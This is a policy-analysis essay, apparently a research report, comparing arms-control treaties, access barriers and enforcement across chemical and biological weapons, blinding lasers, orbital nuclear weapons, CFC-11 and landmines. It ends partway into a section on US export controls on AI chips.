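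Judged by attacks alone, the biological treaty, which has no inspectors, has the better record. Historians have not confirmed that any member has used biological weapons in war since 1975, while Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly. This does not show that inspections are useless, because governments have less reason to use germs in battle, where they act slowly and can spread back to the attacker's own side. The Soviet Union seems to have kept its biological weapons for an all-out war, which did not happen.

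Biological weapons are also easier for a government to hide than chemical weapons. Armies need thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors can count the bunkers and factories this takes. A biological programme can operate in what looks like an ordinary vaccine plant, and a small hidden stock of germs can be grown into a large one. The chemical treaty may therefore have inspectors partly because chemical weapons are easier to inspect. If so, its record would make inspections look more effective than they would be for other technologies.

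It is more useful to compare chemical weapons under earlier and later treaties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but let states keep them and provided no inspectors. The great powers then built enormous chemical stockpiles. CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?* credits the later treaties with making possessors destroy their arsenals, because membership required it. Chemical weapons had not become harder to make in the meantime, so difficulty of access cannot explain the change. But the Cold War had ended, and the United States and Russia may no longer have wanted the weapons.

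### Skills that documents do not carry

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, gives the most developed account of biological weapons as a problem of access. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that analysts pay too much attention to written instructions, when the main obstacle is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that scientists acquire by working together and cannot fully write down. Some of this knowledge is held by individuals, who may not know they have it, and some is held by a team and lost when the team breaks up.

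Her best evidence comes from the Soviet programme. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon work from these alone. A team of the designers had to come and work beside them to fill the gaps in their knowledge, and the staff then needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions. The effort took five years, and the result still differed from the original. These people had money, training, official backing and no police to fear, so a small group starting alone should find the work far harder.

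Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier article, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), adds management to the list of obstacles. She finds that the way a programme organises its work can help or hinder it, in both large state programmes and small ones such as South Africa's. Soviet planners were so rigid that some staff faked results, while poor coordination weakened the American programme. Hymans makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons.

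Her argument explains slow and failed programmes better than it explains restraint. Stepnogorsk eventually succeeded. The United States gave up biological weapons it already had, and dozens of countries now have better laboratories than either superpower had in the 1960s. Tacit knowledge is probably a serious barrier for a terrorist group or a poor state, but it cannot be what stops Germany or Japan from making biological weapons.

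The treaty and export controls also create part of this barrier. Governments have to keep a biological programme secret because the treaty forbids it, and secrecy makes skills harder to share. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that secret programmes tend to be organised in ways that hinder learning. Export controls also force these programmes to buy from many suppliers, and the pieces may not fit together. She wants the biological treaty to have on-site inspections even if the inspectors never catch anyone. In Iraq, the Soviet Union and Japan, the prospect of an inspection or a police raid made people stop work, move equipment or destroy documents and stocks. If she is right about how skills decay, the treaty also helps by ending the legal programmes in which scientists used to learn those skills.

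Past warnings have tended to underrate these obstacles. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that an official American commission predicted in 2008 that terrorists would attack with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by 2013. No mass-casualty biological attack occurred. This mildly supports her view, although we can't tell from one missed forecast whether terrorists lacked the skill, lacked interest or were stopped by policing.

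### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the closest thing to a test of what a private group can do. In the early 1990s it had hundreds of millions of dollars, members with scientific training, and a strong desire to kill large numbers of people. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive that investigators have found outside a government. As far as investigators could tell, its biological attacks harmed nobody, though Bleek says repeated failure did not dissuade the cult.

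The cult was more successful with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo subway. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that this attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500. Other counts put the injured at about 1,000, because many who went to hospital had mild symptoms or none.

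Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the main study of the cult, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). In *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a CNAS report on the launch of the study's first edition, he explains the difference much as Ouagrham-Gormley would. He says a trained chemist can work from instructions, while biology needs "a hands-on feel". So tacit knowledge is a stronger barrier to biological weapons than to chemical ones.

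Enforcement mattered too, although it came late. On New Year's Day 1995, a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound. The cult destroyed most of its stock to hide the evidence. In March, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made more for the subway attack. The threat of discovery probably saved lives, though it may also have hastened the attack. International agreement played little part, since the chemical treaty was not yet in force and treaties constrain private groups only through national laws and police.

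In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before he could stand trial, and some scientists still doubt the case against him. If the FBI was right, the difficulty that defeated a rich cult did not stop one man who had already acquired the skills in a legal job.

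### Can AI replace the missing skill?

If AI systems could teach laboratory skills to beginners, tacit knowledge would become a much weaker barrier and the treaties would have more to prevent. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on the steps scientists use to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, in one four-hour session, how to use AI.

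The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The companies' filters for dangerous biological questions were off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference too small to show that either group did better. The researchers and a separate panel of experts and forecasters had overestimated both the beginners and the help AI would give them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it, and the panel had predicted 27 and 12 percent.

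With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit and even some harm, but a very large benefit is unlikely. The AI group also got further on average, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

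The participants' experience fits the tacit-knowledge argument. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching somebody. The models also made mistakes that beginners could not spot, as Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

However, the study also suggests that some skills in this field are easier to learn alone than experts believed. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for anyone without a teacher. Nine of the 153 untrained people also finished all three core tasks in eight weeks. None of them came close to making a weapon. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, on tasks that the researchers had separated and in some cases simplified, and they did not have to buy materials or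 combine the steps into one project.

The trial also provides no direct evidence about newer AI systems, because it ended in August 2025. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

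### Weapons that armies did not want

Other writers, such as Ward Wilson in *Why you should think of a shovel* (Wilson, 2026), think both treaties were easy to agree on because the weapons worked poorly. Wilson argues that people abandon tools that are dangerous and not very useful, and that biological weapons are both, because nobody can aim them or be sure the disease will not spread back to the attacker's side. He says even a ruthless dictator would not break a treaty to get a useless weapon. Wilson campaigns against nuclear weapons and wants to ban them on the same grounds.

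He supports this by saying that nobody has violated the biological treaty. The Soviet programme shows that he is wrong, and the error damages his whole argument. Soviet leaders promised not to develop these weapons, which he considers useless, and then spent enormous sums on them. Whether or not they saw a use for the weapons, a poor reputation was not enough to make the ban hold.

In *Collections: Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), the historian Bret Devereaux makes a more careful case about chemical weapons, based on how different armies fight. The strongest armies stay hidden, move fast and train junior officers to act on their own. Gas is of little use to them, because it lingers on ground they want to cross, and it is also of little use against them. He estimates that a mask and protective suit cost about $500 to $600 a soldier, less than a rifle, whereas no clothing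 will stop a large bomb. He also says that ordinary explosives do more damage than gas, ton for ton.

Weaker armies, by contrast, dig in, besiege cities and often cannot afford to give their troops protection against gas. Devereaux finds that nearly all large-scale use of gas since the First World War has been in wars between such armies, or against civilians. Iraq turned to gas in the 1980s after its attempt at a fast-moving war against Iran had failed. Assad had few modern bombs, so his alternative to gas was often a barrel filled with explosives and scrap metal.

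Devereaux supports this explanation with evidence of how the same governments treated other weapons. The United States and Russia refused to join the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, yet they agreed to destroy their chemical arsenals. A general moral awakening would not explain the difference. He concludes that states can ban a weapon only once the great powers no longer have a use for it. Landmines fit this conclusion less well, since many states gave them up even though their armies still found them useful.

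Devereaux concedes that foreign opinion can matter. He thinks Assad gambled that using gas would not isolate him much further, and that a government more dependent on foreign support might have decided differently. His theory also allows international agreements to have some effect. If great powers can easily do without a cheap weapon that would help their weaker enemies, they have a good reason to ban it and enforce the ban on others.

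### The chemical taboo

The political scientist Richard Price gives the best-known reply to this kind of argument in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He thinks that neither military uselessness nor fear of retaliation fully explains why armies avoided gas, and that the moral stigma had its own effect. Governments began to condemn gas before they could have known how well it worked. States meeting at The Hague agreed not to use shells designed to spread poisonous gas in 1899 (NDU Press, 2020), 16 years before large-scale gas warfare began.

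The stigma was weak at first, since the Hague promise did not prevent the gas attacks of the First World War. Price's argument is more persuasive for the years after the war. Officers who expected their governments to forbid gas had less reason to train with it or plan for it, and by 1939 most armies were poorly prepared to use it. If the ban helped make gas less useful in this way, Devereaux's evidence that armies had no good use for it would not show that the ban was irrelevant.

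Devereaux doubts that morality restrained anyone in the Second World War. With German troops close to Moscow, he says, Stalin would surely have used gas if he had thought it would help. But Stalin also had to fear a German reply in kind. Iwo Jima in 1945 is a better test, because Japan had little ability to retaliate and its defenders were deep in tunnels that shelling hardly touched. American officers proposed using gas, but President Roosevelt, who had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use it first, reportedly refused. About 6,800 Americans died taking the island. Military usefulness alone does not easily explain Roosevelt's decision.

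The stigma has not protected everyone equally. In Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018), Zach Dorfman observes that gas disappeared from wars between great powers after 1918, but weaker peoples became more likely to be attacked with it. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan in China. All the explanations predict this to some degree, because weak victims have fewer masks, less ability to retaliate and fewer allies to punish the attacker.

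Syria is some of the best evidence that the stigma against chemical weapons can lead to punishment for using them. Assad's government killed far more people with ordinary bombs than with gas, yet it was the gas attacks that led the United States to strike Syrian government targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, again in 2018. Military ineffectiveness alone would have given them no reason to single out gas. Confirmed gas attacks became rare after the 2018 strikes, though by then Assad was also winning the war.

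The war in Ukraine is a harder case. The front has moved slowly for years, and Devereaux's theory would lead us to expect some use of gas in trench warfare. The US government said in 2024 that Russian troops had used a choking agent against Ukrainian soldiers. The OPCW has found riot-control gas, which the treaty forbids in battle, in samples from the front, but has not said who used it. Russia denies using chemical weapons. Nobody has shown that it has used nerve agents on the battlefield, although it once declared a chemical arsenal of nearly 40,000 tonnes. Protective equipment and the old taboo may be holding Russia back, but so may the need to make new weapons, since it destroyed that arsenal under inspection.

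## Four bans on things states were able to make

States could already make blinding lasers, orbital nuclear weapons, the ozone-destroying gas CFC-11 and anti-personnel landmines when they banned them, so these cases help separate the effect of agreement from the effect of difficulty. No one has shown that any state has broken the bans on blinding lasers and orbital nuclear weapons. Manufacturers broke the ban on CFC-11 for several years and then largely stopped, and five European states have recently left the landmine treaty.

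### Blinding lasers

The lens of the eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, so a beam too weak to burn skin can still destroy a person's sight. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some had begun to turn them into weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) names eight countries with reported research programmes, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million, and it had at least five types of prototype. It sent two of them to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them.

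Two laser weapons came close to the market in 1995. Norinco, a Chinese arms company, exhibited a portable "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines and advertised its ability to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army ordered fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, as a first step in a $275 million plan to buy about 2,500. Its official target was enemy optical equipment, but the army said it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away.

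Few governments had asked for a ban on blinding lasers. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that when Sweden and Switzerland proposed one in 1986, most states thought such weapons were science fiction. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which campaigned for the ban. The two new weapons ended much of this indifference because they showed that blinding lasers existed and would probably spread.

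At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose a treaty outright. Human Rights Watch then published details of ten American laser programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in support of a ban. On 1 September, the day after the army awarded the contract for its prototypes, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would back a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently.

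A conference in Vienna adopted the ban on blinding lasers on 13 October 1995 as a protocol to an existing treaty on conventional weapons. Members may not use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, even if the weapon has other functions, or transfer them to anyone, but they may still make and keep them. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it, so the protocol has no inspectors.

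The text of this ban is less simple than Scharre and Lamberth suggest when they cite it as an example of a rule that every army can understand. It exempts ordinary military lasers that blind someone incidentally, and it bans only weapons designed to harm the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. This wording came from the new American policy. Human Rights Watch thought the Pentagon had drafted that policy to protect all its existing programmes, since a laser aimed at a soldier's binoculars would blind the soldier and leave the binoculars intact. Doswald-Beck argues that the protocol does not excuse deliberately blinding someone this way.

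The Pentagon nevertheless went further than the text required. On 5 October, while the conference was still negotiating, it ordered the army to stop the rifle-mounted laser. Norinco also seems to have withdrawn its weapon from the market. Twenty years later, Crootof (2015) wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no member had violated the protocol and no state had ever used such a weapon in war. The second claim may be too strong. Before the ban, American military intelligence had judged it "highly probable" that lasers injured eyes during the Iran-Iraq War, though the soldiers who used them may not have meant to blind anyone.

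In December 2015, a few weeks after Crootof's article, China's military newspaper described "blinding laser weapons" that the country's forces were updating. The protocol allows members to own such weapons, though critics called the updates a breach. The newspaper's report suggests that at least one major power was still interested in them.

A participant in the LessWrong exchange objected that armies had little need for blinding lasers because they could shoot people instead. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion from interviews with people who worked on the American programmes: lasers would add little on a battlefield full of tanks and guided weapons, and they were too heavy, expensive and unreliable for smaller operations. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, but its sources had no obvious reason to understate the value of their own weapons.

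Crootof adds that armies can often achieve the same result with lasers that dazzle people temporarily, as American forces did in Iraq. This substitute is imperfect because, as Doswald-Beck points out, a laser that dazzles at one distance can blind at a shorter one.

So states had some motive to build these lasers, though a modest one. The army had planned to buy thousands of them and dropped the plan as the ban was being agreed, although the lasers had not become harder to make. A Pentagon spokesman explained that the programme did not fit the new policy and that the United States hoped to stop a dangerous weapon from spreading. That hope was reasonable, since British and German forces had already issued protective goggles because they feared Iraq had lasers. The United States gave up a weapon of limited use and gained some assurance that its enemies would not have it. Crootof considers the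 ban a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, because she thinks states find those uniquely effective.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

By the early 1960s, both superpowers could probably have put a nuclear weapon into orbit. They had launched people into space, and in July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and its radiation disabled several satellites.

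The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids members to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on the Moon or station them anywhere else in space. It allows ballistic missiles, which pass through space without entering orbit. Members may visit one another's bases on the Moon but have no right to inspect satellites. In 1963, the United States had supported a UN resolution with a similar rule because it thought its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

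The Soviet Union developed a weapon that stayed just outside the treaty's terms. An ordinary long-range missile would have flown north over the Arctic, where American radars could give about 15 minutes' warning. The Soviet *fractional orbital bombardment system* would send a warhead into a low orbit, and a braking rocket would bring it down before it completed an orbit. The warhead could approach over the South Pole, where the United States had little radar cover.

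US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara revealed the Soviet tests in November 1967, less than a month after the treaty came into force. He said the tests did not violate the treaty, because the weapon would not complete an orbit and the test missiles presumably carried no nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union kept 18 of these missiles in silos from 1969. They had a smaller warhead and were less accurate than the standard version of the same missile.

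SALT II, signed in 1979, banned this system as well. The United States never ratified it, but the Soviet Union retired the missiles in 1983. By then American satellites could detect the heat of a launch anywhere in the world, so the southern route no longer offered much surprise. It is hard to tell how much SALT II contributed to their retirement.

Many people think submarines had already made orbital weapons pointless. A satellite follows a predictable path that anyone with a good telescope can observe, and one in low orbit passes near a particular city only a few times a day. To keep a weapon always within reach of its target, a state would need a fleet of satellites, which an enemy could destroy without nuclear weapons. A submarine can wait hidden near an enemy's coast until it fires.

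This argument explains American restraint better than Soviet restraint. The United States completed its fleet of 41 missile submarines in 1967, while the Soviet Union got its first comparable submarine only late that year. Soviet generals also wanted some of the advantages of orbit, since they paid for a system that used it. The treaty may have kept them from stationing weapons in orbit, but a missile in a silo is also cheaper to maintain and easier to control than one in orbit.

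In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon to destroy other satellites. President Vladimir Putin said Russia opposed putting nuclear weapons in space. That April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution, saying the Council should ban all weapons in space.

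American officials have linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an orbit with unusually high radiation. They do not claim it carries a nuclear weapon, and Russia says it is testing equipment. In April 2025 LeoLabs, an American company that tracks satellites, said the satellite seemed to be tumbling, which could mean it had failed. The same month Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, repeated the concern that Russia was seeking to put nuclear weapons in space. No government had reported one in orbit by then.

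Submarines do not make this kind of weapon pointless, because its targets are in space. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, an American network of thousands of satellites that provides internet access. Russia would struggle to shoot down so many satellites one at a time, but the radiation from one nuclear explosion could disable a large number of them, including Russia's own and China's. The motive to break the treaty has therefore grown since 1967, while other states still cannot look inside a satellite. They can track its position and movement, but cannot reliably determine whether it contains a warhead.

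### CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam and to cool large buildings. In the upper atmosphere, sunlight breaks the gas apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Factories had made CFC-11 since the 1930s from carbon tetrachloride, a common industrial chemical. After the ban, foam makers in China told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

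The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required states to phase out CFCs in stages, with production due to end worldwide by 2010. It restricts trade with countries outside the agreement, and richer members have paid much of poorer members' conversion costs. Every country eventually joined. Governments report their own production to a UN secretariat, and the protocol has no inspectors to check the reports.

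Scientists can check them by measuring the air. Two networks, one of them run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites in total. The agency's factsheet for two studies, NOAA (2021), explains the method. Old foam and cooling equipment leak the gas for decades, so some emissions continue even if nobody makes any more. These leaks should shrink over time, and the amount in the air should fall faster and faster, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly.

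A rough calculation shows how researchers can infer emissions from this. In the mid-2010s the atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and about 100,000 tonnes broke down each year. Without emissions, the total would have fallen by nearly 2 percent a year. It fell by only about 0.5 percent, or 28,000 tonnes, a year, so about 72,000 tonnes a year must have been entering the air. The published estimate, which also allows for winds and mixing, is 69,000 tonnes.

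In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, since 2012, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. They found that changes in the upper atmosphere might explain up to half of the apparent rise, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

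Scientists already suspected eastern Asia because air samples with extra CFC-11 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii also contained more of other industrial gases, and in autumn the wind often brings air there from eastern Asia. Better evidence came from stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which recorded brief spikes in CFC-11 as polluted air passed over. These spikes grew after 2012. Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues then used weather data to simulate how the pollution had travelled, as Dialogue Earth describes.

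Their 2019 study found that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Nature Asia. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts the increase at about 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, a gas that factories usually make along with CFC-11, followed a similar pattern in the same region, which points to new production rather than leaks from old equipment.

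China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties, as HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports. China later said it had arrested people, seized materials and demolished factories. Its inspectors found far smaller amounts of banned chemicals than the air measurements implied, according to idw, a German science news service.

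Emissions then fell sharply. The table gives NOAA's estimates in thousands of tonnes a year. The global figures are uncertain largely because scientists don't know exactly how long CFC-11 survives in the air. This affects every period in much the same way, so the changes between periods are known more precisely than the totals.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
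| 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, think the fall was probably due to stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere. They rule out the pandemic because emissions had returned to their earlier level before the end of 2019. However, China's special inspections took place in late 2018 and 2019, and the related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China had started to fall in 2017 or 2018, possibly before the inspections began. Some producers may have stopped because of earlier enforcement or because they heard that scientists had noticed the emissions.

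The researchers estimate that factories secretly made between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. This is more than the extra emissions because most of the gas is still trapped in new foam and will leak out over decades. If production stays low, the effect on the ozone layer should be small.

CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, calls this the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol and quotes Montzka as saying that the agreement appears to have passed a major test. But exposing the violation took about five years, and the networks had too few stations to locate the rest of the increase. Members have since begun to expand air monitoring in important regions, according to the University of Bristol (2021).

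The case also shows the difference between a government that cheats and one that fails to control its companies. There is no public evidence that China's leaders ordered the production, and they had little reason to protect small foam factories once the emissions embarrassed China internationally. The Soviet leadership, by contrast, was protecting a biological weapons programme it had built itself.

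### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, and it may kill a farmer or a child years after a war ends. Mines cost as little as a few dollars each, and more than 50 countries have made them. Armies value them because they slow an attack and let a small force defend a long front.

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, outlaws the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, although they can ask for more time to clear it. Mines designed for vehicles remain legal. The treaty has no permanent inspectors, so verification depends on members' annual reports and on monitoring by campaign groups, which publish a yearly survey. New minefields are hard to hide because people get hurt, but a secret stockpile would be much easier to conceal. The United States,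 Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

Treaty members had destroyed more than 53 million mines by about 2018, according to CSIS, while countries outside the treaty may still have had about 50 million. Forty-one producers had stopped making mines. Myanmar and North Korea were the only states that had used them in the previous year, although armed groups were laying more homemade ones. Some states outside the treaty also changed their policies. The United States limited its use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, but loosened that policy in 2020, tightened it again in 2022, and agreed to send such mines to Ukraine in 2024.

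Unlike some members, Finland gave up a weapon it wanted. It had planned to use mines to defend its border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, so it stayed out of the treaty until 2012. It then destroyed about a million mines. Poland, which also borders Russia, joined in 2012 too. The Baltic states had joined between 2003 and 2005, according to The Free Press Journal's *Lithuania, Latvia & Estonia Officially Submit Withdrawal Notices From Ottawa Convention*.

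Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed what these governments thought they needed. Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, showing neighbouring armies that mines were still useful. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

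All five cited the danger from Russia. *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2025) attributes the decision to Finland's defence needs in a worse security environment. Finland gave notice on 10 July 2025, and its exit took effect six months later, as the treaty requires. Lithuania's exit took effect on 27 December 2025, according to *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (The Baltic Times, 2025).

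Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reported that Lithuania and Finland were already expected to start making mines. Yet Lithuania's defence ministry said it would not begin formal talks on buying or producing them until its withdrawal took effect. Finland's foreign ministry said, in *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, that leaving would make it possible to start planning for the return of mines. Both governments wanted mines and could easily have got them, but they waited until the treaty no longer bound them. This is good evidence that the treaty had restrained them, though only until they decided that the restraint had become too dangerous.

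Ukraine has also said it intends to leave the treaty, according to StratPost's *Finland Exits Ottawa Anti-Landmines Treaty*. But the exit of a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. This rule stops members from leaving when they most want to use mines, but it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave before a war starts.

### Comparing the four bans

| | Blinding lasers | Nuclear weapons in orbit | CFC-11 | Landmines |
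|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could make it | At least the United States and China | The superpowers in 1967, more states now | Chemical companies | More than 50 countries |
| Who wanted it | Some armies, for limited tasks | Soviet planners in part, and allegedly Russia now | Foam makers seeking a cheaper ingredient | Many armies, above all those facing invasion |
| Main limit on the ban | Allows production and possession | Allows weapons that do not enter full orbit | Old foam and equipment still leak | Members can leave |
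| How others can check | No inspections, but use would injure people | Tracking of satellites, but not of their contents | Measurements of the air | Annual reports, victims and minefields |
| Outcome | No confirmed use since the ban | No known deployment | Years of secret production, then a sharp fall | Large stocks destroyed, then five withdrawals |

Agreement worked best where violations were visible and the motive to commit them was modest. Secret production of CFC-11 left evidence in the air, and the Chinese government had more to gain from closing the factories than from defending them. The landmine treaty came under the most strain when Russia became more threatening. Finland, which had joined the treaty, left because it wanted mines more than before. Neither access nor the agreement can explain the reversal, since mines were no easier to make in 2025 than in 2012 and the treaty's rules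 had not changed.

Blinding lasers do not fit the pattern well. A state could secretly stockpile them without breaking the protocol, yet no use has been confirmed. States' weak motive to use them seems to have mattered more than visibility. Visibility did little to uphold the landmine ban, because the five governments announced that they were leaving. Better monitoring can expose secret cheating, but it cannot stop a member from giving notice and leaving.

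Norway is another exception. Like the five departing states, it borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it has chosen to stay in the landmine treaty. It shares only about 200 kilometres of land border with Russia, so it may need mines less than Finland does. It also hosted the conference that drafted the treaty and has spent heavily on clearing mines around the world, which may make leaving more embarrassing.

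States under serious threat do not always break a ban. The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with annihilation for decades without putting nuclear weapons in orbit, because they had better ways to deter an attack. Landmines, by contrast, are a direct defense against an invading army.

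## How well restricting AI chips has worked

No treaty forbids China from building advanced AI, and its government and companies clearly want to. Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow them by restricting their access to the chips they need. In the earlier model, this raises C, the cost of getting the technology. V stays high, and China risks no penalty for breaking an agreement because it hasn't made one. The chip controls are therefore close to a test of how well an access barrier works without an agreement.

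### The supply chain

Developers train AI models by running calculations over enormous amounts of text and other data. This takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which supply the computing power, or *compute*. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 25,000 GPUs. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* cites expert estimates that the number could rise to millions by 2030.

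Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips but has no chip factories. It took 98 percent of AI chip revenue in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's processors by printing circuits onto discs of silicon. To print the finest circuits, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

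A fast processor sits idle unless data reaches it quickly enough, so AI chips use *high-bandwidth memory*. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States, make it by stacking memory dies. A manufacturer then packages the chip by mounting processors and memory side by side on a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two processors to eight stacks of memory. Other companies build the finished chips into servers, which cloud companies install in data centres.

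AI chips are naturally hard to manufacture because of the physics and skill involved, but Chinese companies did not need to make them as long as they could buy them. The United States imposed a further barrier by restricting sales. It could do this because the few companies that control the essential steps are nearly all in the United States or in places friendly to it. Some international agreement is involved too, since the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, introduced their own export limits in 2023. Like the countries targeted by nuclear supplier controls, China has no say in these restrictions.

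Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output gives an idea of what China can do without Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so Epoch converts both totals into *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The estimates are then 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which means Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

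SMIC, the Chinese factory that makes Huawei's processors, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch expects that gap to last until at least 2030, because SMIC cannot buy the best lithography machines. For now, memory is an even tighter limit. If Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so even the 4 percent figure overstates what China can make alone.

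These figures compare theoretical arithmetic speed. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them into one system, but its software gets less performance out of each chip than Nvidia's does. Huawei may improve faster than Epoch expects. In September 2026, it said its next AI chip would be ready three quarters ahead of schedule, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

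### How the rules changed

The American controls have changed almost every year, sometimes becoming looser. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* notes that people often compare them with the US tax code.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the old ones |
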